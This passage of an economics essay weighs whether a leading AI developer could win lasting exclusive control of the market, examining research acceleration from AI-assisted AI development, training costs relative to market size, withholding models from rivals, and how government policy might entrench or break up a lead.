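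Even a permanent lead in quality would not give a firm exclusive control, because rivals could still sell weaker models. For that, the leader would have to get so far ahead that nobody wanted those models, or stop other firms from building them.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Unlike steam engines, AI models can help design their successors, and they already write much of the code for them. A developer whose model sped up its research could widen its lead over rivals that had nothing similar.

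Suppose the leading firm builds a model that doubles the speed of its research when it is four months ahead of its follower. The table shows how far each firm has progressed beyond that model a year later, measured in months of work at the old speed.

| What happens | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm speeds up | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 months |
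| Each firm doubles its speed when it has such a model | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 24 | 8 | 16 | 16 months |
| Each firm doubles its speed when it has such a model, and again every four months | 56 | 24 | 32 | 4 months |

If both firms speed up, the catch-up lag stays at four months, because the follower goes through the same stages four months later. The gap in capability still doubles, and in the last row it grows to eight times its original size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that firms with similar technical skill could end up with models of very different capability. A four-month lag that matters little today might then give the leader time to win most customers or do something else a rival could not undo.

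The lag itself grows only if the follower never speeds up. Even at its old pace, the follower would have a similar model after four months, so something else would have to keep it from speeding up, such as a shortage of money or chips, a method the leader has kept secret, or a government. The follower could also speed up sooner than shown in the table by paying to use the leader's model in its own research.

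### Whether the acceleration has begun

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. In CORE-Bench, a public test, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

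According to internal Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report that when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

AI speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding, because researchers also do other work. If a researcher spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole job takes 56% as long (0.5 + 0.5/8), so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

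Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress speeding up without any more researchers or chips. In their model, an improvement of one point on Epoch AI's index goes around a loop:

1. A model that is one point better raises research productivity by some fraction, x.
2. More productive research makes training more efficient. Research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in the first should bring about a 1% increase in the second.
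3. More efficient training produces a better model. Past models suggest that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

One point therefore leads to about 6.5 times x further points. If x is above 1/6.5, or about 15%, each point leads to more than one further point, so progress keeps accelerating by itself. Below that, the extra progress dies away.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9% for each point that Anthropic's models gained. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, but Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in between, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated the benefit, so they conclude that AI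 research is not yet accelerating by itself.

This conclusion depends heavily on the second step. The paper also cites an estimate that training efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the dividing line to about 7%, so 9% would be above it. But a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would come to between 2% and 4% a point. The authors also expect x to rise as models improve.

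METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, criticises Anthropic's analysis because people answer such surveys unreliably and because Anthropic overlooked the chance that research speeds up a great deal before AI can do all of it.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient, however capable the AI that improves it. Progress may also stall because AI cannot help with some parts of research, or because experiments need more chips. Such a limit would favour followers, who could make the same rapid progress a few months later and reach the same limit. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid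 acceleration.

### Training costs and the size of the market

A firm behind the leader may know how to speed up its research but lack the money to do so. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two, because training a model is expensive but using it to answer a question is cheap.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025. With these figures, the simple entry formula, √(S/F), gives three or four firms, even if OpenAI's revenue were the whole market.

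The true cost of entry is higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If GPT-5 followed the same pattern, its total computing bill was closer to $10 billion and, by the formula, the market could support only one firm (√1.3 ≈ 1.1).

The market has grown since then. Anthropic alone was reportedly taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). That would support two or three firms at a cost of $10 billion each, but newer models probably cost more to develop.

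The number of firms therefore depends on whether revenue or cost grows faster. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year. If both trends continued, the ratio of S to F would hardly change, and the market would keep supporting about the same number of firms. Sutton described this situation, in which companies spend more on quality as their market grows.

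Anthropic's revenue cannot keep tripling every year for long. At that rate, its $65 billion would exceed the present output of the whole world, about $110 trillion, within seven years. If revenue slows before costs do, fewer firms will be able to pay for the largest training runs. But the leader faces the same limit, because investors will not keep funding models whose sales don't cover their cost. Once the leader's spending levels off, followers can catch up as the cost of matching a given model falls. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway whose track costs half as much to lay every eight months, which would soon leave the first company's head start worth little.

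Small followers may not get the full benefit of these falling costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At the slower rate, the cost of matching a given model halves in about 20 months instead of nine. If better methods work mainly at large scale, rivals with small budgets will fall further behind than Goldstein and Salib expect.

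Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, although even a well-funded follower may be unable to buy enough chips. However, some of the tightest bottlenecks, such as ASML's lithography machines, belong to companies that do not develop AI models and have little reason to help one developer become their only customer.

### Models that rivals cannot buy

A developer that sells access to its best model lets rivals copy the model's answers and use the model in their own research. It could avoid this by limiting access to its own staff or a few trusted customers.

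Suppose imitators need four months to distil a model once they have access to it. If the developer uses the model internally for six months before releasing it, imitators will match it ten months after the developer first had it. If the model also doubled the speed of the developer's research, the developer would by then be 20 months of ordinary progress ahead of them.

Anthropic did something like this when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, the model led on all but one of the tests for which Anthropic published results. The next day, Meta released Muse Spark. On an independent index, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic sold to the public, scored 53, four points below the leading models from Google and OpenAI and one point above Muse Spark.

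Customers who cannot buy the best model can buy from a competitor, and their money helps pay for its next model. In this case the loss cannot have been large, since Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. The company also did not keep the series to itself for long, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to R&D World.

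Withholding a model works best against imitators that depend on distillation. It is much less effective against OpenAI or Google, which do their own research and can hire Anthropic's staff. A leader would also have to be sure that no rival was withholding a model too, because if two developers both keep their best models private, neither can tell which is ahead.

### The only private company left

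A developer that never sold its best model would have to earn money from it another way, perhaps by using it to run businesses in one industry after another. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had talked of Anthropic one day becoming the only private company in the world. Baker had not heard Amodei say this, but said that several people he trusted had told him.

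Kahn reports that Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, also denied it. Amodei's long reply to Baker's criticisms did not directly address the remark, so the remark remains a second-hand report that the company disputes. Amodei did write that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, but he called this very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

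Catalini, an economist at MIT, responded to the alleged remark with an essay arguing that no AI company will end up in that position. AI models are hard to protect from imitation, so he expects most of the profit to go to firms with scarce complementary assets, as in Teece's theory. These assets include chips, customer relationships and the private records that a business needs to adapt a model to its work and check the results. Businesses that do not want to hand those records to an AI company can combine them with an open-weight model. Catalini therefore expects many specialised models to compete.

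His essay is one version of a wider argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, will come from an ecosystem of firms rather than a single one. Frey (2025) gives a different reason in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, arguing that central direction works well for refining a known method, but that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things. The Soviet Union put a man in space first but fell behind in computing, where its centrally controlled research town of Zelenograd could not keep up with Silicon Valley.

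Catalini's main historical example is the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of the most powerful American companies of the 1870s. Standard Oil supplied most of its oil traffic. When an affiliate of the railroad began refining oil in competition with Standard, John D. Rockefeller moved Standard's freight to other lines. The railroad started a price war to attract other shippers, a strike in 1877 used up its remaining money, and Standard bought the affiliate's assets. Within months the railroad was paying Standard 20 cents for every barrel it carried, including barrels from Standard's competitors.

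Rockefeller's dealings with the railroads show that owning essential infrastructure does not guarantee control of the businesses that depend on it. But he could threaten to leave only because other railroads existed. If one AI company had a model that nobody else could match, even its largest customer would have no comparable model to switch to. The example therefore applies only if the AI leader has rivals, which is the point in dispute. Standard Oil also ended up in a very strong position, so profits can move away from the owner of the infrastructure and still go to a single company.

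Catalini's steam example is weaker. He contrasts Boulton and Watt's control of their engine with the value that went to the cotton trade, which supplied about half of British domestic exports by 1830. But Watt's patent had expired thirty years earlier, and even while it was in force, most new engines were not Watt's.

These examples mainly concern who earns the most from a technology, not who controls it exclusively. Goldstein and Salib distinguish the two with a hypothetical in which, by 2045, the world economy has grown to $672 trillion and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each earns $100 billion, or about 0.015% of world output. The companies would be enormous and the economy would depend on them, but none could exclude the others.

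Neither essay rules out a permanent lead. Catalini expects the leading developers to hold the market for the most capable models for quite some time. His argument that customers will settle for cheaper models depends on those models being good enough. A leader whose research kept accelerating might offer something that no amount of private data could match.

### What governments could do

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how governments could help a few AI companies take over much of the economy, an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind other countries first exempt AI companies from ordinary laws. The companies use this advantage to buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics. The companies then become partners of the state because their models matter to national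 security. Eventually, they can punish a country or company by cutting off its access to AI.

Carvalho accepts that this concentration of power depends on how easily and cheaply competitors can catch up with the best models. If they can catch up within months, a country that loses access to one model can soon use another. Even his extreme case involves a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, rather than one.

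Governments could also protect the leaders by accident. Suppose a new law requires tests and paperwork costing $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of wanting such rules because they would burden smaller rivals. Amodei answers that many of the laws his company has supported exempt small firms or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn agrees with Amodei on regulation and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them.

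An exemption solves the problem for a small start-up, but not for one that has outgrown the exemption and is about to challenge the leaders. Catalini worries more about limits on how capable an open-weight model may be, because they would remove the main alternative to the leaders. Frey warns that established companies lobby for licensing rules and longer patents, and that non-compete agreements keep knowledge from spreading. He wants governments to keep markets open to newcomers, as American authorities did when they broke up AT&T. Goldstein and Salib think governments should do nothing about concentration for now. In their view, a few months of high profits reward the leader for its research, and followers soon compete those profits away.

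Anthropic has also called for a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, with checks on compliance. A pause by every developer would preserve the leader's advantage while it lasted, but rivals could catch up if only the leader paused.

Restrictions on foreign customers are more likely to create rivals. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The British government has since begun to assess how much losing access to the best American models would harm the country, and it cites a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for British AI. These sums are small compared with the cost of a leading model. But a government that fears being cut off may pay for a domestic supplier that private investors would not support, as China has done in lithography.

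A government could also end a firm's exclusive control of the technology. Catalini points out that states can nationalise a company or force it to share its models, and that they have most reason to do so where AI is most valuable, in areas such as hacking and defence. The American government used a milder version of this power when it made AT&T license its patents in 1956. If a state seized the leading AI developer and banned its competitors, the lead might last much longer than it would in an open market, but the state rather than the firm would decide who could use the technology.
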